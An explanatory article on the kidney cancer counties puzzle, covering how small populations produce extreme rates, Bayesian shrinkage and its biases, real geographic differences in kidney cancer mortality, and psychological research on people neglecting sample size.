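# The Kidney Cancer Counties Puzzle and the Law of Small Numbers

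## What is the kidney cancer puzzle, and what solves it?

The kidney cancer counties puzzle is a teaching example in statistics. The US counties with the lowest death rates from kidney cancer are mostly rural, with few inhabitants, and so are the counties with the highest. Chance explains most of this pattern, because a rate computed from few people varies widely, which puts many small counties at both ends of the ranking. People who see only one half of the pattern tend to explain it by something in rural life, such as clean air or distant hospitals. Statisticians have used the example in teaching since the late 1990s, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made it famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), in a chapter on the "law of small numbers". He and his colleague Amos Tversky gave this ironic name to the mistaken belief that small samples closely resemble the population they come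 from.

### The two maps

The best-known account of the puzzle, *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) in the magazine *American Scientist*, begins with a map that shows in teal the tenth of US counties with the lowest kidney cancer rates. These counties are very rural and mostly in the Midwest, the South and the West. Howard Wainer, a statistician at the National Board of Medical Examiners, remarked that it is tempting to credit the clean living of the countryside, with its unpolluted air and water and fresh food without additives.

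The same map shows in red the tenth of counties with the highest rates. They too are very rural and lie mostly in the Midwest, the South and the West, and they often border teal counties. A reader who sees the red counties first can just as easily explain their rates by rural poverty, citing little access to good doctors, a fatty diet, and too much alcohol and tobacco.

The trap also works in the other order. The statistician Andrew Gelman first shows an audience the high-rate counties and asks why most of them are in the centre-west of the US. His slides for *Teaching Statistics*, a talk for fellow teachers, list some likely guesses (pollution from farms, poor medical care, an older population). The next map shows that the low-rate counties are mostly in the centre-west too.

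Each story sounds plausible until you see the other map. A cause that protects country people should put more rural counties at the low end of the ranking and fewer at the high end, and neighbouring counties should have similar rates because they tend to share their air, water and way of life. Still, the two maps alone don't quite refute rural causes. Some rural counties could be truly healthy and others truly unhealthy, while cities are all much alike, and that would also put rural counties at both ends. The reason to look elsewhere is that chance alone can produce such a map when counties are this small, as a little arithmetic shows.

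### Why small counties swing

A rate here is the number of cases or deaths per 100,000 people at risk per year. The two maps that teachers use show mortality (deaths) rather than incidence (new diagnoses). *Bayesian Data Analysis*, a standard textbook (Gelman, Carlin and colleagues, 2013), prints both, with captions specifying deaths from cancer of the kidney and ureter among white men from 1980 to 1989.

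The rates in those maps are also age-adjusted, which means they are recalculated as if every county had the same mix of ages. Without this adjustment, a county with many older people would look more dangerous because cancer kills mostly older people. The adjustment rules out an older population as the explanation for a high rate, but it doesn't remove the effect of chance.

Suppose the men in two counties have the same underlying risk, meaning the long-run rate if chance averaged out. The counties' recorded rates will still differ in any given decade, because one happens to have a death or two more. Statisticians call such differences sampling variation, and the typical size of the chance error in an observed rate its standard error.

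The Poisson distribution is the usual model for counts of rare, independent deaths. Its standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a count from the average, equals the square root of the expected count. As the expected count grows, the standard deviation therefore grows too, but it becomes a smaller fraction of that count. If 100 deaths are expected, the standard deviation is 10, or a tenth of the expected count. If 4 are expected, it is 2, or half.

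To get from counts to rates, write *r* for the underlying risk and *T* for the person-years of observation, that is, the number of people times the number of years. The expected number of deaths is *rT* and its standard deviation is √(*rT*). Dividing by *T* turns the count into a rate, so

standard error of the rate = √(*rT*) / *T* = √(*r* / *T*).

A hundred times as many people therefore gives a tenth of the error.

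Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, put the average risk at 4.65 deaths per 100,000 a year. The table shows how large the effect would be over ten years in four counties with exactly that risk.

| People at risk | Expected deaths in ten years | Standard error of the rate, per 100,000 a year | Chance of no deaths (rate 0) | Chance of a rate of 10 or more |
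|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.465 | 6.8 | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 4.65 | 2.2 | 1% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 46.5 | 0.68 | practically nil | practically nil |
| 1,000,000 | 465 | 0.22 | practically nil | practically nil |

The smallest county cannot record its true rate, since that would take 0.465 of a death. It has about a 63 per cent chance of recording no deaths (a rate of zero), a 29 per cent chance of one death (a rate of 10) and a 7 per cent chance of two (a rate of 20). Each of these rates looks remarkable, even though the county's risk is ordinary. The county of a million will show a rate between about 4.2 and 5.1 in 95 per cent of decades, so with an ordinary risk it has almost no chance of appearing on either map.

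The textbook maps count only white men, so the number at risk in a county is less than half its population, and the samples in small counties are even smaller than their populations suggest. A county with 1,000 people at risk, for example, has well over 2,000 inhabitants.

In *Reproducing the kidney cancer example from BDA*, Robin Ryder rebuilt both maps from the textbook's data and again found the shaded counties mostly in the middle of the country. He pointed out that a county of 1,000 people will probably have no kidney cancer deaths, which puts it in the lowest tenth, but a single death would move it to the highest tenth and so from one map to the other. His maps differ a little from the printed ones, which he attributed to adjustments the textbook does not fully explain.

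Wainer made the same point by plotting every county's age-adjusted rate against its population. The points form a triangle lying on its side, with rates from 0 to 20 per 100,000 among the small counties at the left and near 5 among the largest at the right. These rates are close to the figures in the table, which were calculated as if every county had the same risk.

Gelman explains the idea to students with two exams, one with 100 questions and the other with a single question, marked 0 or 100. A student who can answer 60 per cent of the questions in a subject will score close to 60, give or take 5, on the long exam. On the short one, the same student has a 60 per cent chance of scoring 100 and a 40 per cent chance of scoring 0. If many such students sit each exam, those who sat the short one will fill the lists of both the top and the bottom scorers. Small counties appear at both ends of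 the kidney cancer rankings for the same reason, because chance moves their rates more than those of large counties.

The table assumes the same risk in every county, but real risks differ. Gelman and the physicist Phillip Price allowed for this in a simulation. They kept the real counties and their populations but gave each county an underlying risk drawn at random, unrelated to its size or location. Then they drew a number of deaths for each county from the Poisson distribution and shaded the tenth of counties with the highest observed rates. If observed rates had followed true risk, the shaded counties would have been scattered at random. Instead, they were concentrated in the Mountain and Plains states, and the map looked much like an earlier one of real kidney cancer deaths. The average county in the simulation had 80,000 people, while the shaded counties had an expected average of 16,000.

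That is strong evidence that the map can be explained without a rural cause. Some counties may still have unusually high or low risk, but observed rates alone are a poor way to find them.

### The most dangerous equation

Wainer's "most dangerous equation" is the general form of the square-root rule. He named it after Abraham de Moivre, the French mathematician who described it in 1730. For the average of *n* independent observations,

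standard error of the average = *σ* / √*n*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of a single observation. The county formula is a special case. Treat each person-year as an observation worth 1 if it contains a death and 0 if it does not. When the risk *r* is small, the standard deviation of such an observation is very nearly √*r*, and dividing by √*T* gives √(*r* / *T*) again.

Wainer was looking for an equation that is dangerous not to know. Other equations are dangerous to know, and his example is *E* = *mc*², which helped lead to the atomic bomb. He considered the equation for linear regression and Truman Kelley's equation for pulling an observed value towards the average of its group. He chose De Moivre's because ignorance of it had lasted longest, misled so many different fields and done so much harm.

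His oldest case is the Trial of the Pyx, the test of English coinage that began in 1150. Officials weighed a batch of coins, say 100 at a time, and for almost 600 years they let the total be off by one part in 400. Heavy coins partly cancel light ones, so the error allowed for 100 coins together should be only about ten times the error allowed for one. The rule allowed a hundred times, as if errors grew in proportion to the number of coins. Someone at the mint could have picked out the heavy coins, recast them at the proper weight and kept the leftover gold while staying comfortably within the limit.

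The kidney cancer map is the second of Wainer's five cases, and the enthusiasm for small schools is the third. The last two are weaker. The fourth is a newspaper list of the ten safest and ten least safe cities for drivers among the 200 largest in the country. None of the ten largest cities is on either list, which Wainer explained by de Moivre's equation. But even if size had no effect, the ten largest would miss both lists about one time in three. Every listed city has more than 120,000 people, so chance variation should be modest. Traffic also seems to be a factor, because four of the least safe cities are in northern New Jersey and three more are Washington and its neighbours Alexandria and Arlington. The fifth case is the wider spread of boys' test scores. Wainer reasoned that a mental trait carried on the X chromosome, of which girls have two copies and boys one, should vary about 40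 per cent more among boys. National school tests showed a difference of only 3 to 9 per cent, and he needed several further assumptions to explain the discrepancy.

Wainer also made a slip in the passage on kidney cancer, where he wrote that the variation of the mean is "inversely proportional to the sample size". This is true of the variance of the mean, *σ*² / *n*, but not of the standard error, which falls only with the square root of *n*. Between the county of 1,000 and the county of 100,000, the standard error drops from 6.8 to 0.68, a factor of ten, but Wainer's sentence could lead a careless reader to expect a factor of a hundred. He criticized the mint for the same confusion of *n* with √*n*.

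### Where the example came from

The first people to draw such maps were looking for causes of cancer. *Empirical Bayes procedures for stabilizing maps of U.S. cancer mortality rates* (Manton, Woodbury and colleagues, 1989) described mapping death rates as a powerful way to find possible causes, since one can compare where people die with where they are exposed to some hazard. Specialists knew that rates from small populations are unstable well before anyone turned this into a puzzle for students, and the paper offered a method of adjusting for it. The paper applied the method to county deaths among white Americans from 15 kinds of cancer from 1950 to 1979. Two of the maps showed the counties with the highest kidney and ureter cancer death rates, before and after adjustment.

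Gelman and co-authors did that. The online lesson *Kidney cancer example* credits the example to a paper that Gelman published in 1998, a year before the simulation with Price. Gelman and Nolan's 2002 handbook for instructors, *Teaching Statistics*, includes it as an exercise called "Where are the cancers?" among the activities for the first week of class and returns to it in a later chapter on Bayesian statistics. *Bayesian Data Analysis* has the version with two matching maps, of the highest and the lowest tenth, using deaths from the 1980s. *Choropleths*, a Stanford lecture by Sun (2026) on maps that colour each region according to a statistic, presents a map of kidney cancer death rates, followed by a "choropleth mystery" for students to solve.

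Most people know the puzzle from Kahneman, and many of them wrongly credit it to Wainer and Harris Zwerling. Wainer wrote the 2007 article alone, and it mentions Zwerling only as his co-author on the study of Pennsylvania schools. The example did not start with Wainer either. His bibliography includes Gelman and Nolan's handbook, and Kahneman noted that the example appears in a book intended for statistics teachers.

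Kahneman's version of the puzzle uses new diagnoses instead of deaths, as the LitCharts study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow* confirms in its summary of the chapter. Wainer's article had already begun this change, switching from "deaths" to "cases" within two paragraphs. The statistical lesson is the same, but the numbers differ. More people get kidney cancer than die of it, so incidence rates are based on larger counts and have proportionally smaller chance errors. The change also weakens one of the false explanations. Poor medical care is a plausible explanation for many cancer deaths in a county, but a much worse one for many diagnoses, since people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed.

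Kahneman's version also adds a political detail. LibreTexts' *The Small Numbers Fallacy*, a textbook page by Matthew Van Cleave that follows Kahneman closely, puts both the lowest and the highest counties in "traditionally Republican states". The detail doesn't explain the cancer rates, but it gives readers one more fact to build an explanation on. To explain the solution, Van Cleave borrows Kahneman's large jar of marbles, half red and half white. Someone who draws two marbles at a time will get a single colour in half of the draws, but with five at a time this happens in only about one draw out of sixteen. He then calls this tendency of small groups towards extremes "the law of small numbers". Tversky and Kahneman had used the phrase for the opposite, the belief that small samples behave like large ones.

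## How can a county with a truly high risk be found?

Counties probably do differ in their underlying risk of death from kidney cancer, because people in some counties smoke more, weigh more or see a doctor later than people elsewhere. But chance produces most of the extreme rates on the kidney cancer maps, so ranking counties by observed rate isn't enough to find the ones where the risk is truly high.

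The success of any method depends on how much the true risks differ between counties. In their simulation, Gelman and Price gave the underlying risks a standard deviation of about 1.04 deaths per 100,000 a year, chosen to match earlier estimates from real deaths. That is far less than the ten-year standard error in a county of 1,000 people (6.8) and far more than in a county of a million (0.22). The observed differences are therefore mostly real among the largest counties and almost all noise among the smallest.

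### How shrinkage works

Statisticians move each county's observed rate towards the overall average, and move it further when the county has less data. This is called shrinkage, and the Poisson-gamma model is a common way to do it.

The calculation starts with what you would believe about a county's risk before seeing its death count. Gelman and Price described the underlying risks with a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities set by two numbers, here 20 and 430,000. Its mean is 20 / 430,000, or 4.65 per 100,000, and its standard deviation is √20 / 430,000, or 1.04 per 100,000.

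Suppose the county then records *y* deaths in *T* person-years. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of that count for each possible risk, and Bayes' rule uses these probabilities to revise the starting belief. The revised belief, known as the posterior distribution, is another gamma distribution, with the numbers 20 + *y* and 430,000 + *T*. Its mean is the shrunken estimate:

estimated risk = (20 + *y*) / (430,000 + *T*).

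In effect, this method adds 20 imaginary deaths and 430,000 imaginary person-years to each county's real record. A county of 43,000 people observed for ten years has a real record of the same size, so its estimate falls halfway between its own rate and the average of 4.65 deaths per 100,000 person-years. Estimates for smaller counties fall closer to the average.

The last column of the table gives the probability, under the same model, that the county's true risk is in the top tenth (above about 6.0).

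| People at risk | Deaths in ten years | Observed rate, per 100,000 a year | Estimated risk | Chance that the true risk is in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 4.55 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 4.77 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 20 | 5.00 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 700 | 7.0 | 6.90 | over 99% |

The small county with one death has a higher observed rate than the county of a million, but a lower estimated rate. This reversal is justified because 700 deaths provide far more evidence about a county's risk than one death does.

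### The opposite bias

Gelman and Price showed that a map of shrunken estimates also misleads, although these estimates are usually more accurate than observed rates. In their simulation, where risk was unrelated to size, the counties with the highest shrunken estimates had an expected average of 190,000 people, compared with 80,000 for all counties and 16,000 for those with the highest observed rates. The Plains states, prominent on the map of observed rates, almost disappeared from the map of estimates.

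The simulation counted only one year per resident, so its rates were noisier than those in the table's ten-year examples, and its cut-offs apply only to it. The cut-off for the highest tenth of observed rates was 11.2 per 100,000, which any county with fewer than about 8,900 people would exceed with a single death. For shrunken estimates, the cut-off was 5.0 per 100,000. No county could exceed that with one death, since even 21 / 430,000 is only 4.88 per 100,000.

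The bias arises because a small county's estimate stays near the average whatever its true risk. Over ten years, a county of 1,000 people with a true risk of 7 per 100,000 a year can expect only 0.7 deaths. It would need seven to get an estimate above 6.0, and the chance of seven or more is about one in 100,000. A county of a million with the same risk would almost certainly have an estimate above 6.0. So even if each estimate is the best available guess for its county, the list of the highest estimates will leave out nearly all the small counties with a high true risk.

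Gelman and Price found the same problem in data on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Officials had measured it in 5,677 homes in the mid-Atlantic states, between 1 and 261 per surveyed county. In a model with the same sample sizes, counties with fewer than about six measured homes were too likely to be flagged by their observed averages and not likely enough to be flagged by their shrunken ones. Much of West Virginia had few measurements, so it would look uniform on a map of shrunken estimates even if its radon levels varied widely. A health department that used such a map to decide where to warn people could overlook some badly affected counties.

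Significance tests don't solve this problem. Consider a test that flags only counties whose rate is more than two standard errors above average. It would flag a county of 10,000 people with a true risk of 6 per 100,000 in about 15 per cent of decades, but a county of a million with the same risk almost every time. In a large enough county, even a trivial excess is statistically significant. Testing some 3,000 counties would also produce around 70 false alarms if none of them had an unusual risk.

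For continuous measurements such as radon levels, one score flags small and large counties equally often. It divides the difference between a county's measured level and the average by the spread expected from real differences and chance together. But the small counties it flags have lower true levels, on average, than the large counties it flags, so the score is hard to interpret as a measure of danger.

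Drawing several maps did work in the simulation. For each map, the computer picks a risk for every county at random from that county's posterior distribution and shades the tenth of counties with the highest risks. A county without any data would be shaded on about one map in ten, and a large county with a very high rate would be shaded on nearly all of them. If the model is right, a county's size no longer affects its overall chance of being shaded. Gelman and Price printed four such maps. Wyoming had no shaded counties on one and several on each of the others, so the data were not enough to tell whether its risks were high. They recommended drawing three to seven maps and trusting only patterns that appear on most of them. But they thought conflicting maps would confuse most audiences, and they knew of no satisfactory map for general use.

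### Why Florida stands out

Another limit of shrinkage, seen in the textbook data, is that a high smoothed rate may reflect an older population. When Ryder smoothed the county rates with a gamma(15, 200,000) distribution, the middle of the country no longer dominated both maps, and many of the counties with the highest rates were in Florida and New England. Gimond's *Pitfalls to avoid*, a chapter of an online textbook on spatial analysis, uses only the deaths from 1980 to 1984 and applies empirical Bayes, which estimates the average and spread of the risks from the data. Florida also stood out in that analysis, and Gimond linked this to its older population.

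Both analyses divided deaths by population without adjusting for age. Smoothing removed much of the noise and left a real difference in death rates, but that difference may exist only because Floridians are older, a problem statisticians call confounding. More data wouldn't help, because Floridians would still be older in a larger sample.

The results also depend on a data file that nobody seems to have fully documented. Ryder was only fairly sure which columns held the deaths, called the population columns "some measure" of population, and could not identify the rest. A student project, *Bayesian Inference*, calculates observed rates from the file that average about 2.3 per 100,000 a year. This gives some reason for concern, because the gamma(20, 430,000) distribution it then applies has a mean of 4.65. Shrinkage towards this higher mean raised the median county's rate from 1.9 to 4.1. If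 the mean is wrong, shrinkage biases the estimates for small counties in the same direction.

Age adjustment is difficult in small counties because the usual method requires a death rate for each age group, and some groups may contain only a few people. Richards, Berkowitz and colleagues (2009) described an alternative for sparsely populated counties in *Choropleth Map Design for Cancer Incidence, Part 1*. This method applies the state's death or diagnosis rate for each age group to the number of local people of that age, which gives an expected count to compare with the observed one.

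The shrinkage formula can also adjust for age. A county's estimated risk, relative to others with the same age mix, becomes (20 + observed deaths) / (20 + expected deaths). In the earlier example of a county of a million people with 700 deaths, 465 deaths would be expected if the county's ages were typical, so its estimated risk is 48 per cent above average. If it has so many retired people that 650 deaths would be expected, the excess is only 7 per cent.

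Florida's age-adjusted rates look very different. The ASCO Post's *Trends in Cancer Mortality in the United States and U.S. Counties* summarizes a 2017 study by Ali Mokdad and colleagues, who estimated age-standardized death rates in 3,144 counties. In 2014, counties in south Florida had very low rates of death from kidney cancer. The deaths in the textbook data occurred some thirty years earlier, and south Florida's rates fell in the meantime, so age may not explain the whole difference.

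### Where kidney cancer risk really differs

The rural explanation of the high-rate map is partly true. *Temporal trends and demographic-geographic disparities in kidney Cancer mortality* (Gou, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that the age-adjusted death rate in 2020 was 6.4 per 100,000 outside metropolitan areas and 5.0 inside them. In 1999 the rates were 6.7 and 6.0, so the gap has doubled. These rates are based on thousands of deaths, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. But a gap of 1.4 is small compared with the chance errors in the smallest counties, and it doesn't explain why the lowest rates are also rural.

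Gou and colleagues suggested that cities have more radiologists and better access to newer drugs, and that rural patients are diagnosed and treated later. They did not test this explanation.

States differ too. Their age-adjusted death rates in 2023 ranged from 3.70 to 8.19, with North Dakota, Missouri and Louisiana among the high states and California and Massachusetts among the low ones. Small numbers are still a problem at this level, because the state with the fewest deaths had only 24, which implies a standard error of about a fifth of its rate. SEER's *Cancer of the Kidney and Renal Pelvis (Invasive)*, a table from the National Cancer Institute's statistics programme, ranks the states and Washington, DC, by men's death rates from 2008 to 2012. Wyoming ranked 47th of 51, but the interval for its rank ran from 8th to 51st.

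Mokdad's county estimates for 2014 ranged from 2.1 in Summit County, Colorado, to 9.7 in Buffalo County, South Dakota. Buffalo County has only about 2,000 people, so its estimate must rely heavily on data from other places or years, and I would not put much weight on its exact rank. The wider pattern is more convincing. The ASCO Post lists high rates in several regions, including some counties in the Dakotas with large Native American populations.

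New diagnoses among American Indians and Alaska Natives point to the same area. *Kidney Cancer Trends, Risk Factors, and Interventions*, a 2026 statement from the Kidney Cancer Association, reports a rate among men in these groups of about 19 per 100,000 in the East and about 65 in the Northern Plains. According to the statement, smoking and obesity are likely causes, since both have long been common in the Plains. The two sources agree less in the Southwest, where the statement reports lower incidence but Mokdad's study found high death rates in some counties around the Four Corners. Incidence and mortality can differ, though, and the county figures include all residents, not only American Indians and Alaska Natives.

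Researchers disagree about what causes the clusters. In *New cancer mortality rate study highlights health disparities across the country* (2017), a report from the Fred Hutch cancer centre in Seattle, Mokdad attributed the study's cancer clusters to poverty, access to care and habits rather than to carcinogens in the environment. The oncologist Daniel George was less sure. In a *Letter from the Editor* (2024) in a medical journal, he noted that lung and bladder cancer are also linked to smoking but have quite different maps from kidney cancer's, and he wondered whether mining and drilling for fossil fuels might contribute to kidney cancer. This is reasonable to test, but so far the idea is based only on something that the shaded places on a map have in common. A proper test would compare counties with and without extraction, after allowing for age, smoking, obesity and medical care.

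### Hiding small counts and pooling them

Official statistics omit the noisiest rates. Under the rule in *Suppression of Rates and Counts*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows no count or rate based on fewer than 16 cases or deaths. The threshold comes from the Poisson distribution, in which a count of 16 has a standard error of 4, or a quarter of the count. (The CDC page mistakenly describes the error as 25 per cent "larger" than the rate; the National Cancer Institute's *Suppression* does not.) The rule also protects patients' privacy.

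At 4.65 deaths per 100,000 a year, a county needs about 69,000 people to expect 16 kidney cancer deaths in five years. The rule therefore hides most of the counties that create the puzzle. The smaller counties that remain will tend to look dangerous, because the rule removes any with a low count. A county of 50,000 people, for example, will appear in a five-year table only if it records at least 16 deaths, which is a rate of 6.4 or more.

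The CDC warns that a withheld rate is not necessarily low, but people easily mistake blank areas on a map for low-rate ones. A 2020 post on Gelman's blog, *All maps of parameter estimates are (still) misleading*, criticized a map of coronavirus cases that left thinly populated areas unshaded. Nevada had more cases per person than Ohio but looked much safer on the map.

Another option is to pool years or neighbouring counties until the counts are large enough. CDC pools five years of new diagnoses for each county. For a rare cancer, even twenty years can be too few. In *Cancer Mortality Rates by County*, a set of maps from an older cancer atlas, 1,753 counties had too few data on bladder cancer deaths among white men from 1950 to 1969. These were more than half the counties in the country but had only 8 per cent of the deaths. The atlas also mapped State Economic Areas, which are larger units.

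Halving the standard error by pooling takes four times as many person-years. Pooling also loses detail, as Gimond pointed out. A hazard that affects one county for three years may not show up in an average of six counties over ten years.

Newer models are designed to pool data less crudely. Wissler Gerdes, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Small Area Statistics and Developing a Novel Mapping Tool*, presented a system that supplements each area's data with data from neighbouring areas and other years. It estimates rates of eight cancers by county and ZIP-code area, including places whose rates might otherwise be withheld. It also gives probabilities alongside the rates, which helps because uncertain estimates can look like measured rates on a smooth map. Gelman and Price had warned that models of this kind can reduce the bias against small counties but don't generally remove it, and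 that areas with few data will still look too uniform.

### Do extreme counties stay extreme?

A simple check is to take the counties with the highest rates in one period and see whether their rates are still high in the next. High rates should persist if they reflect a lasting difference in risk rather than luck. The textbook data would allow this test if Ryder is right that they contain separate death counts for 1980–84 and 1985–89.

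A county of 1,000 people with one death in the first five years has a rate of 20 per 100,000, but the shrinkage formula gives an expected rate of 21 / 435,000, or 4.83 per 100,000, for the next five. In a county of a million people with 350 deaths, the rate should fall only from 7.0 to about 6.8.

We can learn little about one small county's risk from its next rate, which will probably be either 0 or at least 20. A large group of small counties provides better evidence. Suppose that 300 counties of 10,000 people each record six deaths in five years, a rate of 12. Their combined rate in the next five years should be about 4.65 if all counties have the same risk, or about 5.4 if risks vary as Gelman and Price assumed. The standard error of the combined rate is only about 0.2, so the second period would distinguish fairly clearly between these two possibilities, but it could not show which of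 the 300 counties had high risks.

The check can miss a hazard that appeared or disappeared between the two periods. It also doesn't separate a hazard from other lasting differences. For example, Florida had an older population throughout the 1980s, so its unadjusted death rate should have stayed high in both halves of the decade.

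## Do people ignore sample size?

The county maps mislead only readers who don't account for each county's population. Psychologists call this error sample-size neglect and have studied it for more than fifty years. It is common, but its frequency depends heavily on how the question is worded.

### The 1971 questionnaire

The research began with a questionnaire that 84 people filled in at two psychology meetings, which Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, date to 1969. Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, asked them to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had confirmed their theory with a significant result (*z* = 2.23, or 2.23 standard errors from zero). The respondents then estimated the chance that another 10 subjects, analysed separately, would also give a significant result on a one-tailed test.

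The median answer was .85. Tversky and Kahneman put the correct answer at about .48, and only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between .40 and .60.

If the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment found, halving the number of subjects reduces the expected *z* by a factor of √2, from 2.23 to 1.58. A one-tailed test requires 1.645, so the second group has a 47 per cent chance of reaching significance. The chance becomes .48 if the true effect may be larger or smaller than the first estimate and every size seemed equally plausible beforehand. Anyone who doubted the theory from the start should give a lower figure. On the assumptions that give .48, an answer of .85 would be about right for a second group of 53 people.

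The law of large numbers guarantees that very large samples resemble their population. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people apply this law to small samples too.

In another of their questions, which is closer to the county puzzle, a doctoral student tests 40 animals and finds one surprising effect (*t* = 2.70, where *t* is a measure much like *z*). He repeats the study on 20 more, the number respondents typically recommended, and gets a weaker effect in the same direction that is not significant (*t* = 1.24). The most common advice, given by 30 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups. But the difference was about half a standard error, which chance easily explains. The second effect was two-thirds the size of the first, about as good a replication as anyone could expect from 20 animals.

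The questionnaire has limits as evidence. Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that their respondents were typical of psychologists. The answer of .85 could also come from a different mistake, such as reading "significant at the 5 per cent level" as "95 per cent likely to happen again". They also reported no version of the first question with a larger second group, so the questionnaire can't show directly that people ignore sample size.

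### An older law with the same name

A serious law of small numbers already existed when Tversky and Kahneman named their "law". In 1898 the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz published *Das Gesetz der kleinen Zahlen* ("The Law of Small Numbers"), a short book about the Poisson distribution and the regularity of rare events.

Bortkiewicz's best-known example is the number of Prussian soldiers who died from horse kicks. The usual version of the data covers 10 army corps over 20 years, with 122 deaths, or 0.61 per corps per year. From that average alone, the Poisson distribution predicts that about 109 of the 200 yearly records will show no deaths, 66 will show one and 20 will show two. The actual numbers were 109, 65 and 22. The distribution also predicts 0.6 records with four deaths, and there was one, so chance could explain that corps's bad year without bad horses or bad riding.

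Unlike its namesake, Bortkiewicz's law is sound, and the calculations for the small counties rely on it.

### The hospital problem

Kahneman and Tversky tested people's intuitions about sample size more directly in a 1972 paper. In its most famous problem, a town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Around half of all babies are boys, but the percentage varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60 per cent of the babies are boys. Participants had to say which hospital recorded more such days.

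The correct answer is the smaller hospital. For more than 60 per cent of a day's babies to be boys, at least 10 of its 15 births must be boys, which has a probability of about 15 per cent. At the larger hospital, at least 28 of 45 must be boys, which has a probability of about 7 per cent. Over a year, this comes to about 55 such days in the small hospital and 25 in the large one.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, reported the answers of 95 undergraduates. Fifty-three thought the two hospitals would record about the same number of days, 21 chose the larger and 21 the smaller. The students who expected a difference therefore did no better than chance at choosing the right hospital. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* gives smaller counts for the 1972 paper (28, 12 and 10 out of 50), but the proportions are similar.

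People also ignored sample size in other problems. When students estimated the chance that a group of men would have an average height above six feet, they gave the same figure for groups of 10, 100 and 1,000. Another problem involved an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are one colour and one-third another. One person draws 4 red balls and 1 white, and someone else draws 12 red and 8 white. The odds that the urn is mostly red are 8 to 1 after the first draw and 16 to 1 after the second, so the second is better evidence. Most people choose the first because 80 per cent of its balls are red, compared with 60 per cent in the second.

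People who ignore sample size also trust large samples too little. *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (Rabin, 2000) cites a 1972 finding that people, on average, thought there was more than a 10% chance that over 750 of 1,000 babies born on a given day would be boys. The true chance is almost zero. Someone with this belief could dismiss a high death rate in a county of a million people as bad luck.

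These results have mostly held up. In a recent preregistered experiment, psychologists gave nine of the 1972 problems to 623 people online and reproduced the original results for eight of those problems. But in later studies cited by Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021) in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, the share of people who solved the hospital problem ranged from 0 to 85 per cent. People tend to do better when the question is about a more extreme day, when the hospitals differ more in size, and when the larger hospital comes first in the list of answers. If people had no feeling for sample size, changes like these shouldn't help so much.

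### One sample or many

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997), in *Intuitions About Sample Size*, traced much of the disagreement to the wording of the original hospital problem, which covers a whole year. Solvers therefore have to compare how widely two long series of daily percentages vary. In 1977 the psychologists Evans and Dusoir had tried a simpler version, asking people which hospital is more likely to have over 60 per cent boys on one day.

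The correct answer is the same for both questions, but it is easier to reach for the simpler one because most people already believe that a larger sample is a better guide to the truth. If the large hospital's percentage is likely to be closer to 50, a figure above 60 is more likely in the small one. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer argued that this belief doesn't help with the original version because it doesn't explicitly cover how widely the results of many samples will spread.

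They collected studies in which people chose from three answers: the larger sample, the smaller sample or no difference. In 29 studies that asked about many samples, the median share of correct answers was 33 per cent, which is what guessing would give. In six studies that asked about a single sample, the median was 76 per cent. The two sets of scores barely overlapped.

That is a big difference, but it comes from only six studies, and some of the questions differed in more than the number of samples. In one pair, men register at two post offices, 25 a day at one and 100 a day at the other. The many-sample version asks which office has more days with an average height of six feet or more. The single-sample version asks which office's average was closer to the national one yesterday, which nearly reveals the rule. Evans and Dusoir's two wordings are a fairer comparison because they differ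 little except in the period, and they still produced a gap, though a smaller one. With only two answers to choose from, 85 per cent of participants were right about the single day, compared with 55 and 70 per cent in two tests about the year.

The reason for the gap is less certain. In one experiment, 21 people who had failed a many-sample problem were asked to recall it. Eleven remembered it as a question about a single sample and only three remembered it correctly, which suggests that many had answered the wrong question. But later experiments that tested Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's explanation found no evidence for it.

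The county maps involve the harder kind of question. Each county's rate is a single sample, but the puzzle is about how some 3,000 of these rates are spread out, and why those of small counties fall at both extremes. The maps are also harder than the hospital problem because readers have to notice for themselves that population matters. A map shows where the counties are, whereas in the hospital problem readers are given both sizes and asked for a comparison.

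In a single-sample version, researchers would ask people whether ten years of deaths give a better estimate of the risk in a county of 1,000 people or in a county of a million. Most people would probably choose the large county, but many of them could still attribute the pattern on the maps to rural life. Nobody knows how many would, because the county example is only a demonstration, and teachers report the explanations people tend to give without a count or a comparison group. To test this, researchers could show one group the map alone and another group the map with each county's population, then compare how many people in each group blame or credit rural life.

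### Causes before chance

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman attributed the county trap to two habits of fast, automatic thinking, which he called System 1. The first is to pay more attention to the content of a message than to its reliability. People who hear that 60 per cent of 300 older voters in a telephone poll support the president will remember that older voters support the president, but forget how many were polled. The second habit is to look for causes. People think of country life as an explanation because it could plausibly cause or prevent cancer, and they don't think of small populations because those can do neither.

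The experiments test only parts of this account. The height estimates and the hospital problem show that many people give the same answer whatever the sample size. The advice to the doctoral student shows that researchers will look for a cause when chance is enough to explain a result. But these studies didn't measure attention. Someone who fails the hospital problem may have overlooked the hospitals' sizes, or noticed them without knowing how to use them. A preference for causes can't easily explain that failure either, since the problem contains no causal story. Kahneman interprets such results by dividing thinking into fast and slow, but Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer explain them without that division.

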